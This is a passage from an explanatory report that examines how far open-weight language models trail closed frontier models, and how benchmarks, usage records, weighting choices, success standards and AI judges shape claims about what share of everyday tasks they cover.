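One possible explanation is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data. A contaminated model can reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out, and its score then overstates how well it answers new questions. Contamination can happen by accident, because people discuss public benchmarks widely online and developers may not filter out every copy.

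Developers can also train towards a known test without using its questions. If a benchmark tests repairs to Python programs, a developer can create thousands of similar repair tasks and train the model on them. Unlike memorising answers, this teaches the model a skill that helps people who repair Python programs, but it raises the public score more than the model's general ability. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that open-weight developers do more of this than closed ones, so its four-month figure may be too low.

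Both explanations suggest that the private benchmarks are closer to the truth. The researchers also speculate, as they acknowledge, that the lag on real work is even longer, because developers train on the general kinds of task that private benchmarks contain, and closed developers have more customers to learn from.

Two other explanations suggest that the private benchmarks exaggerate the lag. The first is that companies hosting open-weight models sometimes run them badly. An evaluator who wants to keep questions secret can't safely send them to a developer such as DeepSeek, so evaluators often use another host that promises not to keep any data. Closed models are less affected because their developers usually run them or closely control who does.

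Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, highlighted an early comparison in which OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b got noticeably different scores on the same maths competition depending on the host. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since turned such comparisons into a regular index. It runs the official weights on its own machines as a reference and gives each host the same tool-use tasks, hard academic questions and long documents. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22 percent on the tool-use tasks, compared with 37 percent for the reference. The worst hosts of GLM-5.2 got at most half the reference score on the hard questions because they cut the model off before it finished reasoning. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

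Hosts may store the weights in fewer bits to save money, limit the length of the input or misread the model's requests to use a tool, according to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*. Even a small drop in score can have a large effect on the measured lag. Suppose an open-weight model should score 52 percent but a poor host brings it down to 49. The model misses the 50 percent threshold, and the measured lag keeps growing until the next good open-weight model comes out, perhaps three months later. Careful evaluators compare several hosts to avoid this, but the researchers say subtle problems are hard to rule out.

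A poor host affects users as well as measurements. If it cuts responses short, users get worse answers than the model's benchmark scores suggest, and they may blame the model.

The second explanation is that some private benchmarks were not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The organisers of ARC-AGI had to send its questions to closed models through the developers' servers, which exposed the questions to those companies. If either kind of access helped closed models, they crossed thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, which makes the lag look longer than it is.

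The public and private benchmarks also test different things. All three benchmarks that the researchers classify as reasoning are private, and reasoning is the category with the longest lag. Open-weight models may do worse on private benchmarks partly because they are weaker at reasoning, though the researchers think privacy matters more. Data quality varies too. Many of the public scores come from the developers themselves, and only six of the 17 benchmarks (three public and three private) fully passed the researchers' check for independent and comparable testing.

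The difference between private and public benchmarks probably reflects some training towards public tests, since SemiAnalysis noticed the same thing in its own use of K3. But nobody has shown how much of the difference comes from such training. A fairer test would give new questions to closed models and to open-weight models that the evaluator runs itself.

### Why the trends disagree

The researchers also found that the lag was shortest in January 2025 and has grown since, on both private and public benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly says the gap reopened in 2025 after briefly closing. SemiAnalysis, however, says catch-up time has halved. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which applies a method like Raschka's to the Intelligence Index, also reports that the lag fell, from nearly 10 months to between 2 and 3.5 months.

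| Measured by | Period | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Mid-2026 | Intelligence Index | 2 to 3.5 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Cloutier and colleagues | April and June 2026 | Agentic benchmarks | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Study of 17 benchmarks | Spring 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
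| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Study of 17 benchmarks | Spring 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

SemiAnalysis and the study of 17 benchmarks give similar estimates of the lag on public tests in 2026, but they differ on early 2025. Both measure from the release of o1-preview in September 2024. For every threshold that DeepSeek-R1 crossed, the study counts to January 2025, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. SemiAnalysis averages several benchmarks, and R1 was still 12.1 points short on that average. It therefore counts to May, when DeepSeek released an improved version of R1, which gives 8.5 months. The lag of about five months in 2026 is an improvement if compared with the SemiAnalysis figure, but not if compared with the study's.

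The starting month matters just as much in *How far behind is open-source AI?* The study's longest lag is for DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, and its shortest lags are for R1, released a month later. A chart is likely to show open-weight models catching up if it starts with V3, but falling behind if it starts with R1.

SemiAnalysis also had two more months of data than the study, including GLM-5.2 in June, but this can't be the main reason, because GLM-5.2 took six months to catch up, longer than K2.6 had taken in April. And SemiAnalysis has no private benchmarks of the kind on which the study found the longest lags.

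The size of the lag in 2026 is therefore better established than whether it is growing or shrinking. Most estimates from public tests are between three and six months, but the lag may be longer on unfamiliar tasks. Predictions that it will soon disappear or keep growing each rely heavily on one way of measuring it.

### Why a lag isn't a share of tasks

Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337 points are 92 percent of Fable 5.2's 368, but that doesn't mean K3.1 Pro can do 92 percent of what Fable can, because the ratio depends on where the scale starts. If Artificial Analysis subtracted 200 points from every score, the models would be the same and still 31 points apart, but their scores would be 137 and 168, a ratio of 82 percent.

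The same is true of the ECI, and Epoch AI warns that the index's absolute values mean nothing by themselves. In May, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, which was 95 percent of GPT-5.5 Pro's 159.4. That percentage depends on Epoch's decision to set GPT-5 at 150, so it isn't evidence that open-weight models cover 95 percent of tasks.

The indices also contain few tasks that resemble everyday requests. Artificial Analysis gives a quarter of its Intelligence Index to coding, a quarter to science and a quarter to office work, most of it long projects in which an agent can take up to 500 turns. The rest consists of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions. The index is therefore very useful for choosing a model for hard work but of little use for judging how well a model handles simple requests, such as shortening an email.

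Epoch's formula shows how much the effect of a gap depends on the difficulty of the task. Take two models 8 points apart and give them the ARC-AGI puzzles. If the better model has an ECI of 150, it should solve 72 percent and the other one 33 percent. If both models improve by 20 points, they should solve 99 and 97 percent. The gap on the index is still 8 points, but a difference of 39 percentage points has shrunk to about two. (The weaker model still fails about five times as often, which could matter if the failures are costly.)

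Estimating coverage from a lag requires knowing how many everyday tasks closed models learned to do during that time. The lag probably makes almost no difference to correcting spelling and might make none to writing a complaint to a shop, but it matters more for furniture assembly. Scores on Epoch's test, which uses photos from three furniture builds, rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. If the scores rose steadily, the best open-weight model would get about 44 percent when the best closed one gets 80, a difference that someone building a wardrobe would notice.

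## Which tasks are counted and how they are weighted

If a model is bad at helping with furniture assembly, its coverage falls only to the extent that people ask for that help. The best evidence of what people ask for, and how often, comes from records of real use, and the largest sets are from ChatGPT, Claude and OpenRouter. Typical use differs so much among these sets that the same model could have quite different coverage depending on which one someone picks.

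### What people ask ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. To protect privacy, nobody on the team read the messages. Software removed personal details, and then one of OpenAI's models assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The team compared the model's labels with human ones on a public set of conversations.

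Three broad topics made up about 77 percent of ChatGPT use. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and health, accounted for 29 percent. Writing and seeking information each accounted for about 24 percent by the summer of 2025. About two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text the user supplied. Only 4.2 percent of messages were about programming. The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later.

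The sample leaves out accounts on business, enterprise and education plans, and people who used ChatGPT without logging in. It also leaves out users who said they were under 18, users who opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, and deleted conversations.

OpenAI now updates these figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026, again only from individual accounts. OpenAI warns that the data probably understate business and technical use, because they exclude enterprise accounts and its coding agent, Codex. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) quotes Signals figures of 28.8 percent for practical guidance, 28.1 percent for writing and 37.3 percent for work-related messages. It doesn't give the month, so the share of work-related messages may have partly recovered since mid-2025, or the figures may be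 from an earlier date. Pictures and other media are the fastest-growing use, at 7.8 percent of messages, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

### Claude and OpenRouter

The latest edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), samples conversations every day, whereas earlier editions each used a seven-day sample. An AI classifier labels the main output of each conversation in the chat app or in Cowork, a product for longer tasks. The most common outputs are explanations (17 percent), documents and reports (15 percent) and guidance (11 percent). Code and other technical work make up about a sixth. Personal use accounts for around 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends.

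These output shares exclude Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so they understate how much programming people do with Claude. Even so, Claude's users are far more technical than the general population. Roughly 30 percent of Claude use is for tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 4 percent of American workers.

*State of AI*, from December 2025, still has the most detailed breakdown of OpenRouter usage by topic. Its researchers had no access to the text of any request. OpenRouter ran a Google text classifier on about 0.25 percent of prompts, all from users who had agreed to share data in exchange for a discount. The classifier processed at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, and most of the charts leave out requests that fitted no category. Programming grew from about 11 percent of tokens to more than half during 2025. Among open-weight models, about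 52 percent of tokens went to roleplay, such as interactive stories and conversations with invented characters. The data don't include companies' internal systems or models that people run on their own machines.

### Why the records disagree

Estimates of programming's share differ partly because some count tokens and others count requests. *State of AI* reports that programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones. If programming accounts for half of the tokens, it therefore accounts for only 20 to 25 percent of requests. That is still about five times its share on ChatGPT, mainly because OpenRouter serves developers.

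Conversations can involve very different amounts of work. Anthropic found that people who write a blog post in the chat app or Cowork typically go back and forth 13 times, while the typical Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Counting messages would therefore give a blog post written in chat or Cowork 13 times the weight of one written in Claude Code.

The gap is even wider for roleplay, since only 0.4 percent of ChatGPT messages were about games and roleplay. Some of this gap comes from how the categories are defined, because OpenRouter's also includes adult content and some creative dialogue, while OpenAI counts fiction as writing. But *State of AI* also suggests that people choose open models for roleplay because they often have looser content filters. In 2025, a claim that open-weight models did most of what their users wanted would have been largely about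 roleplay.

The mix of tasks can also differ a lot between two groups of users, even when the categories are the same. Ma and colleagues applied OpenAI's categories to 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, a public collection from people who got free access to a chatbot in exchange for sharing their logs. They classed 61.1 percent as work-related, compared with 37.3 percent in the Signals data. Users wanted the model to produce something in 74.8 percent of the Australian conversations, compared with 39.8 percent in the Signals data. About 11 percent of the Australian conversations were in Persian, and Ma and colleagues warn against treating the sample as representative of Australia.

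*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) covers 202,590 conversations from the complete histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The study recruited these users through a site for paid online microtasks, so office workers are probably underrepresented. Personal use made up 55 to 64 percent of conversations in every country, and coursework was about as common as work.

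| Records | Unit | Programming | Personal or non-work use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, from Chatterji and colleagues | Messages | 4.2 percent | 73 percent in June 2025 |
| Claude chat and Cowork, from Anthropic | Conversations | About a sixth, including other technical work | About 35 percent on weekdays, nearly 50 percent at weekends |
| OpenRouter, from *State of AI* | Tokens | More than half by late 2025 | No figure |
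| WildChat in Australia, from Ma and colleagues | Conversations | 6.1 percent | 38.9 percent |
| Donated ChatGPT histories, from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Conversations | No figure | 55 to 64 percent |

The figures in the last column aren't quite comparable because researchers define work differently. OpenAI classifies messages by whether they seem to be part of someone's work or employment. Anthropic has a separate category for coursework. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a Microsoft study, counts PhD students' research as work, along with side projects that could help someone earn more. A doctoral student's thesis therefore counts as work for Microsoft, probably as coursework for Anthropic, and possibly as neither for OpenAI.

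A bigger problem for estimating coverage is that a task's topic is a poor guide to its difficulty. The practical guidance category includes both a jogging plan and a question about chest pain. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that it doesn't separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice, although both were common in some of the countries they studied. Nobody can work out an open-weight model's coverage from the 29 percent figure without knowing which tasks it includes.

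### What "everyday" could mean

According to BGR's *What Do People Use ChatGPT For*, OpenAI has described ChatGPT use as "getting everyday tasks done" and pointed to the large share of conversations about guidance, information and writing. It is reasonable to define everyday tasks this way, as the frequent ones, but which tasks are frequent depends on whose records are used. Debugging, for example, would be near the top of a list based on OpenRouter's records but would barely appear on one based on ChatGPT's.

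Everyday tasks could also be defined as those that most people have to do at some point, however rarely, such as taxes. Anthropic found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. If tasks were weighted by their share of conversations during a week in May, taxes would count for almost nothing, even though most adults have to deal with them.

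"Everyday" could also mean "not professional". This would exclude the request to make a client email more polite, which almost any model can handle, and include some quite difficult private matters. Of the WildChat conversations specifically about Australia, Ma and colleagues classed 16 percent as consumer services and 11 percent as law or government. Some were about ordinary problems, such as vehicle warranties or complaints to a regulator, that a model could easily get wrong because the right answer depends on Australian law.

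People who call a task "everyday" often just mean that it is easy. If they mean easy for current AI models, the claim that open-weight models can do most everyday tasks becomes true by definition. Suppose everyday tasks are those with a difficulty of at most d, and the open-weight model can do everything up to d. Its coverage is then 100 percent, no matter how many harder tasks people have or how badly it does on them.

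Hardly anyone would state this definition openly, but people can start using it without noticing when a model fails. After GPT-5.6 got the German tax letter wrong, for example, a defender of the model could say that tax law was never an everyday task. If people remove every failed task from the list, no result can count against the claim. A safeguard is to choose the tasks before seeing how any model does on them.

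The definition "easy for people" avoids the circularity. A researcher could pick tasks that take an ordinary adult less than ten minutes and test how many of them a model can do. The result could be well below 95 percent, since models still do poorly on some tasks that people finish quickly.

### The same model at 95 percent and 67 percent

The following example is invented. Suppose people's requests fall into four groups, and an open-weight model succeeds at a different rate in each:

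| Group | Success rate | Share of requests | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick questions | 99 percent | 60 percent | 5 percent |
| Writing | 98 percent | 25 percent | 10 percent |
| Coding help | 90 percent | 10 percent | 25 percent |
| Long agentic jobs | 50 percent | 5 percent | 60 percent |

The model's coverage depends on which shares serve as the weights:

**by requests: 0.60 × 99 + 0.25 × 98 + 0.10 × 90 + 0.05 × 50 = 95.4 percent**

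**by tokens: 0.05 × 99 + 0.10 × 98 + 0.25 × 90 + 0.60 × 50 = 67.25 percent**

Both lines describe the same model, so one person could truthfully report 95 percent and another 67. The first figure would be much easier to promote.

The token shares are invented, but tasks do differ greatly in length. Anthropic reports that in work conversations with Claude, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation takes about a fifth as many. An app uses at least 15 times as many tokens as an explanation, even without counting Claude Code.

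The 95.4 percent figure is also sensitive to small changes in the mix of requests. If one request in a hundred moves from quick questions to long agentic jobs, coverage drops to 94.9 percent, below the claimed 95. If five in a hundred move, it drops to 93 percent. This could happen just because people start asking for more.

Most people would care less about the average than about how often the model lets them down. Suppose each person makes 20 requests a week, each with a 95.4 percent chance of success, and failures are independent. Then:

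**chance of a week without a failure = 0.954²⁰ ≈ 0.39**

So 61 percent of people have at least one failure in a given week. A product with 95 percent coverage could easily get a reputation for being unreliable.

That calculation assumes that everybody has the same mix of requests. Suppose a quarter of people make all the coding and agentic requests, and the rest only ask quick questions and want help with writing. Everyone still makes 20 requests a week, and overall coverage is still 95.4 percent, but the model now succeeds on 98.7 percent of requests from the larger group and 85.5 percent of those from the smaller one. About 77 percent of the larger group have a week without a failure, compared with 4 percent of the smaller group. Across both groups, 59 percent do, up from 39 percent when everybody has the same mix. A headline figure of 95 percent would be too low for three-quarters of these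 people and much too high for the rest, which may be why people can disagree about it and both be right.

### Choosing weights for a decision

A household deciding whether to pay for a frontier model should start with its own requests. It can look at its chat history, so national averages are of little use. In the second version of the example, a family that never codes could expect the open-weight model to handle nearly 99 percent of its requests. The family might give extra weight to the few requests where a mistake would be serious, such as those about tax or medicine.

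For a company's budget, the share of tokens is more informative than the share of requests, and the share of actual spending is better still. Suppose the company in the example pays the same price for every token and moves everything except the long agentic jobs to an open-weight model. It has moved 95 percent of its requests but only 40 percent of its tokens, so 60 percent of the old bill remains even if the open-weight model is free.

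Tokens are a worse guide to what the company stands to lose if the model is not good enough. A mistake in one sentence of a contract can cost more than a mistake in a long report that nobody reads, even though the report uses more tokens. Working time is probably a better weight for productivity, but it can also miss what matters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7 percent of 207,049 sessions in which researchers used Claude, and an estimated 27.6 percent of researchers' working time. But the scientists whom Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. A laboratory choosing a model might therefore get a different answer depending on whether it weights tasks by sessions, hours or importance.

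A government that wants to know whether open-weight models would serve its citizens should give each person the same weight. Counting conversations in usage records gives heavy users far more weight than others. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's sample, the median user had 60 conversations and the average was 162. A quarter of the users had 15 or fewer, so their needs hardly affect the count. The records also leave out people who don't use AI, who might be the main reason for a public programme.

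A convenient weighting can be far from representative of the languages people use. More than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), but English accounts for 83 percent of the tokens in *State of AI*. Weighting by those tokens would therefore hide much of the drop in accuracy that some open-weight models have outside English. A ministry in Pakistan would want to give a lot of weight to translation between Urdu and English, which is a common use there but isn't a separate category in the global data.

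Governments need different weights for different decisions, so a single national figure can't serve them all. A finance ministry estimating how much a country could save by switching would weight tasks by spending, as a company would.

### Tasks that never reach the records

All of these weightings are based on requests people actually made. Someone who assumes an AI can't read a relative's handwriting, or doesn't want to upload a medical letter, leaves no record of the task. The same is true of someone who tried a weaker model once in 2024 and never went back.

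Records also exaggerate success when people repeat what works. Suppose someone tries a model on ten weekly chores. It can do seven of them, so the person goes on using it for those, and drops the other three after one attempt each. After a year the log contains 364 successes and three failures. The model has succeeded on 99 percent of requests but only 70 percent of the chores. (Retries push the other way. A person who rewords a failed request four times before giving up adds five failures to the log for a single task.)

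Failures are hard to spot even among requests that people did make. Chatterji and colleagues had a model judge whether users were satisfied, based on what they wrote next. By July 2025, clearly good exchanges were more than four times as common as clearly bad ones. But the model has to mark an exchange as unknown when the user leaves without replying, whether they gave up in frustration or got exactly the right answer.

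A task's share of chatbot messages can fall because people have started using other tools for it. Technical help fell from 12 percent of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to around 5 percent a year later, while AI coding was growing quickly. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had moved to coding tools and agents outside ChatGPT. Treating the falling share as falling demand would give code too little weight.

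New users also take time to discover what they want from ChatGPT. OpenAI sorted messages into 53 kinds of task and found that, six months after signing up, people had tried twice as many kinds as in their first 28 days. A record of someone's first month therefore misses about half of the kinds of task they will have tried by the sixth. The count is cumulative, so it can't fall, and the doubling doesn't prove that people became more ambitious. The analysis left out people who sent no messages in their first 28 days, so anyone who signed up and found no use for ChatGPT is missing.

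*State of AI* proposes that developers have a stock of valuable work that no current model can do, and that they try each new frontier model on it. In this theory, when a model succeeds, they build their systems around it and keep using it. About 40 percent of the users who took up Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, or Claude 4 Sonnet in May, were still active five months later, a much higher share than among people who started later. The theory fits this pattern, but so does the simpler explanation that people who try a model in its first weeks are keener than those who come later. The researchers could not see what the users were working on.

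Some tasks that are missing from usage records may still be ones AI can do. In a survey linked to Claude usage, Anthropic found that people thought AI could do a larger share of their work than the company's records showed it doing in their occupation. Anthropic attributes this to the survey reaching heavier users and to nobody doing every task in an occupation. But some people may also have easy tasks they haven't yet handed over, and an open-weight model could do those as well as a closed one.

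Tasks missing from the records probably affect absolute coverage more than relative coverage. If people gave up on a task because the best closed model couldn't do it, an open-weight model that also fails is no worse, so adding the task raises relative coverage and lowers absolute coverage. The exception is work that only the newest closed models can do. People have had little time to try it, so it is rare in the records, and leaving it out makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

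Researchers outside the AI companies have few ways to fill these gaps. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most of the data and often publish research on questions they chose themselves. It says the public collections lean towards casual use, although the Australian part of WildChat leans towards work. In a pilot, Anthropic ran studies of Claude usage that three outside research groups had designed. A similar arrangement could let outsiders choose the tasks and weights for a coverage estimate, but the estimate would still be based on what people have typed into Claude.

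## What counts as good enough, and what direct tests have found

Two people who agree on which tasks to count and how to weight them can still get very different coverage figures if they disagree about when a result is good enough. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, uses the history of airliners to discuss this decision. Around 1965 many people expected planes to keep getting faster, and Boeing treated the 747 as secondary to a supersonic airliner. Sixty years later most airliners still resemble the 747, because supersonic planes were too expensive and too noisy to justify halving the time of a transatlantic flight.

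Raffel, who does research on language models, wonders whether they will go the same way. He doubts that a model needs to be able to settle an Erdős conjecture to give someone a taco recipe, and he suspects that a good-enough model is much smaller than today's frontier models. He also thinks good tools can make up for a weaker model. When Willison asked Fable to fix a small display bug, it built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, then fixed the bug by changing two lines. Raffel believes a weaker model with the right tools would have done the job better.

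By this reasoning, a model is good enough once a better one is not worth the extra cost. That definition is sensible, but whether a model meets it depends on the task and the user, and Raffel doesn't estimate how many tasks have reached that point. The comparison with airliners also leaves out reliability, since someone who settles for a weaker model may get a wrong answer, while passengers on a 747 nearly always arrive.

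### Five standards for one letter

Suppose a tenant gives an open-weight model a lease and asks for a letter ending it. The lease requires two months' notice and can end only on the last day of a month. The tenant writes on 5 December 2026, so the earliest possible end date is 28 February 2027. The table shows invented results for one model, judged by five common standards.

| Standard | How to check it | Result |
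|---|---|---|
| Correct against a known answer | The letter gives 28 February | Pass |
| Acceptable to an expert | A housing adviser would send it unchanged | Fail: it leaves out the second tenant named on the lease |
| Preferred or tied in a blind comparison | A judge who can't see the models' names finds it no worse than a frontier model's letter | Pass: the frontier model left out the second tenant too |
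| Accepted without a retry | The tenant sends it | Pass |
| Successful every time | Ten attempts all give the right date | Fail: one attempt gives 5 February |

This letter would pass a benchmark that checks the date, and a company that logs retries would count it as a success. The tenant might learn about the missing name only when the landlord rejects the letter. The user's verdict is probably all that matters for a taco recipe, but the adviser's verdict matters more for a notice letter. A housing association that sends thousands of such letters also has to care about the one attempt in ten with the wrong date.

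Real tests show similar splits. *APEX-SWE* (2026) grades finished code by whether it passes its tests and by a rubric for quality. On tasks that connect several services, the open-weight Kimi K2 Instruct scored 75 percent on the rubric but passed only 18.3 percent of the tasks. The closed Grok 4 passed about twice as many, 36.3 percent, but scored 46.4 percent for robustness, compared with K2's 72.1. A reviewer who read the code without running it might well choose K2.

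A small change to one standard can also move the result a lot. *JoyFrontBench* (2026) gives coding agents a list of criteria that a web page has to meet, some of them mandatory. On its public problems, the same pages had an average success rate of 58.2 percent with a pass mark of 0.75 and 44.9 percent with a pass mark of 0.90.

Requiring success every time lowers the figure further. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), tasks passed on 19.3 percent of single runs, but only 13.8 percent passed five times out of five. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed every time. (Consistency alone is not enough. By the definition in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), an agent that fails the same task every time has a perfectly consistent outcome.)

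### The Stanford study of local models

The closest thing to a measured coverage figure is 71.3 percent, from *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025). The team, mostly at Stanford, wanted to know how many requests people could move from data centres to their own machines. It tested more than 20 open-weight models that use at most 20 billion parameters for each token, though some are much larger in total. The best, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, has about 120 billion parameters and needs something like a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory.

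The requests came from four collections. WildChat supplied 500,000 real chatbot prompts, and NaturalReasoning supplied 500,000 questions, mostly about science, mathematics and computing. MMLU Pro and SuperGPQA are multiple-choice exams. An answer to a WildChat prompt counted as correct if an AI judge found it at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. For NaturalReasoning, an AI judge compared the answer with a reference answer, and for the exams the model had to choose the right option.

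| Collection | Questions | gpt-oss-120b | Best local model for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 500,000 | 88.9 percent | 97.8 percent |
| NaturalReasoning | 500,000 | 64.9 percent | 88.3 percent |
| MMLU Pro | 12,000 | 80.4 percent | 92.4 percent |
| SuperGPQA | 26,500 | 51.5 percent | 77.0 percent |

The unweighted average of the four results for gpt-oss-120b is 71.4 percent, almost exactly the published figure, so SuperGPQA's 26,500 graduate-level questions seem to count as much as half a million chats. Weighting every question equally would give about 76 percent, and counting only the chats would give 89 percent. Someone interested in everyday use could reasonably prefer the chat figure, but nearly half of the chat prompts were about arts, design, entertainment and media, which is a poor match for what most people ask ChatGPT.

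Saad-Falcon and colleagues also sorted the questions by occupation. On chat, gpt-oss-120b did about equally well across occupations, from 84.8 percent in arts and media to 93.4 percent in computing and mathematics. Results on the exams varied much more by subject.

| Subject | WildChat | MMLU Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 93.4 | 90.6 | 72.8 |
| Business and finance | 89.3 | 82.9 | 52.5 |
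| Healthcare practice | 88.9 | 78.8 | 48.0 |
| Law | 87.1 | 61.5 | 43.6 |
| Arts and media | 84.8 | 75.5 | 36.2 |

The exam questions are harder than most chats, which explains part of the difference, but the exam's standard is also stricter. In a chat about the law, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B could give the same wrong answer, and the judge could fairly call it a tie.

The chat score is therefore a kind of relative coverage, measured against an open-weight model rather than a frontier one. Among closed models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.5 percent on the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 88.1 and GPT-5 81.9. If the score meant that gpt-oss-120b could handle 89 percent of chats, it would also mean that GPT-5, then one of the best models available, could handle only 82 percent.

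The published figure rose from 23.2 percent in 2023 to 48.7 percent in 2024 and 71.3 percent in 2025. Both the models and the machines improved a lot in that time. The study paired the 2023 model with a graphics card that had 24 gigabytes of memory, and the 2025 model with a Mac that had more than five times as much. On an iPhone 16 Pro, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compressed to four bits per parameter, got 38 percent.

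### Choosing the best local model for each question

The study's highest figure is 88.7 percent, for a system that always picks the best local model for each question. As with the perfect router in the cancer study, no real system can choose that well.

Multiple-choice questions also make it look better than it is. Suppose 20 models have no idea of the answer and each guesses at random among ten options. The chance that at least one of them is right is:

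**1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88**

Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it probably still accounts for some of the jump from 51.5 to 77 percent on SuperGPQA. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that picking from more than 20 local models but only three closed ones helps their system beat the closed models on reasoning.

The 88.3 percent for NaturalReasoning is also hard to reconcile with the study's appendix, which gives 63 percent as the share of those questions that at least one local model solved. That is less than gpt-oss-120b solved alone, so the appendix must use different models or questions, or one of the figures is wrong.

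### What the study leaves out

The study covers only English requests that a model can answer in one reply. It leaves out longer conversations, images, very long documents and, in the main results, tasks that need tools. In a small extra test, gpt-oss-120b running on a Mac completed 28.2 percent of 80 command-line tasks, which suggests that coverage would be much lower for agentic tasks. If one request in ten were a task of this kind and the rest were like the WildChat prompts, the model's coverage would fall from 89 to 83 percent.

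All the local models in the main results date from October 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would presumably do better. They could gain at most 11 points on chat, and most of the room for improvement is in reasoning. But the chat figure could fall if the comparison were a current frontier model instead of Qwen3-235B.

In May 2026, much of the same team published *OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models on more agentic work. Its 508 tasks come from eight benchmarks for research, coding, scheduling and similar jobs. The best local model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 80.3 percent, and the best closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 83.5 percent.

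That result depended on adapting the software to the local model. Simply replacing Opus with the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B in OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, lowered the score on PinchBench, a set of assistant tasks, from 96 to 62.3 percent. Changing the instructions, tools and settings to suit Qwen raised it to 88.4 percent. On the harder GAIA questions, the same changes raised the score from 19.2 to 41.5 percent, still well below Opus's 58 percent. Someone who plugs a downloaded model into existing software might therefore see a much larger gap than the averages suggest.

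### Turning off the lights

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested a more everyday use, a home-automation system that takes requests such as "turn off the tv" and can also write small programs, for example to switch on a light when a door opens. In the first evaluation, scored automatically on 280 cases, the system got 91.8 percent right with the best local model for each step, compared with 95.4 percent when Claude Sonnet 5 handled every step. None of the local models had more than 26 billion parameters.

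They then ran the system in a real home, where a person judged the results of 46 requests. A request succeeded only if the right thing happened, nothing else switched on or off, and the reply contained nothing untrue. The local models succeeded on 36 requests and Sonnet on 40. On simple commands, the local models succeeded on 24 of 26 and Sonnet on 25. On scheduled or automatic actions, the local models succeeded on 12 of 20 and Sonnet on 15. With so few requests, these differences could be due to chance, but they match the automated tests, in which writing code was the only step where the best all-round local model was clearly worse.

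The live test also caught failures that the automatic test could not, because the automatic test accepted any program that compiled and contained the required functions. In the home, some programs ran without an error but always read zero because of a fault in the system's own software. Sonnet also made mistakes. Asked to turn on the lights whenever the living-room door opened, it immediately switched on every light in the house, while the local models correctly replied that the door had no sensor.

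A single accuracy figure can also hide how a model fails. One small model, Gemma4 E2B, took some action on 87.2 percent of requests for devices the home didn't have. The even smaller Qwen3.5 0.8B never acted on any request, so it got a perfect score on requests it should refuse but would be useless in a home.

### How a lenient judge turns 90 percent into 95

Few researchers can pay people to check half a million answers, so they use AI judges. Suppose a model's true coverage is 90 percent, and the judge passes 99 percent of adequate answers and 60 percent of inadequate ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it passes 891 of the 900 adequate ones and 60 of the 100 inadequate ones. The reported coverage is:

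**0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.951**

A model that falls well short of the claimed coverage now appears to meet it. The leniency also makes differences between models look smaller. If a frontier model's true coverage were 97 percent, its measured coverage under the same judge would be 97.8 percent, and a true gap of seven points would look like less than three.

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can undo this. Let r be the reported coverage, a the share of adequate answers that the judge passes, and b the share of inadequate ones that it passes. Then:

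**true coverage = (r − b) / (a − b) = (0.951 − 0.60) / (0.99 − 0.60) = 0.90**

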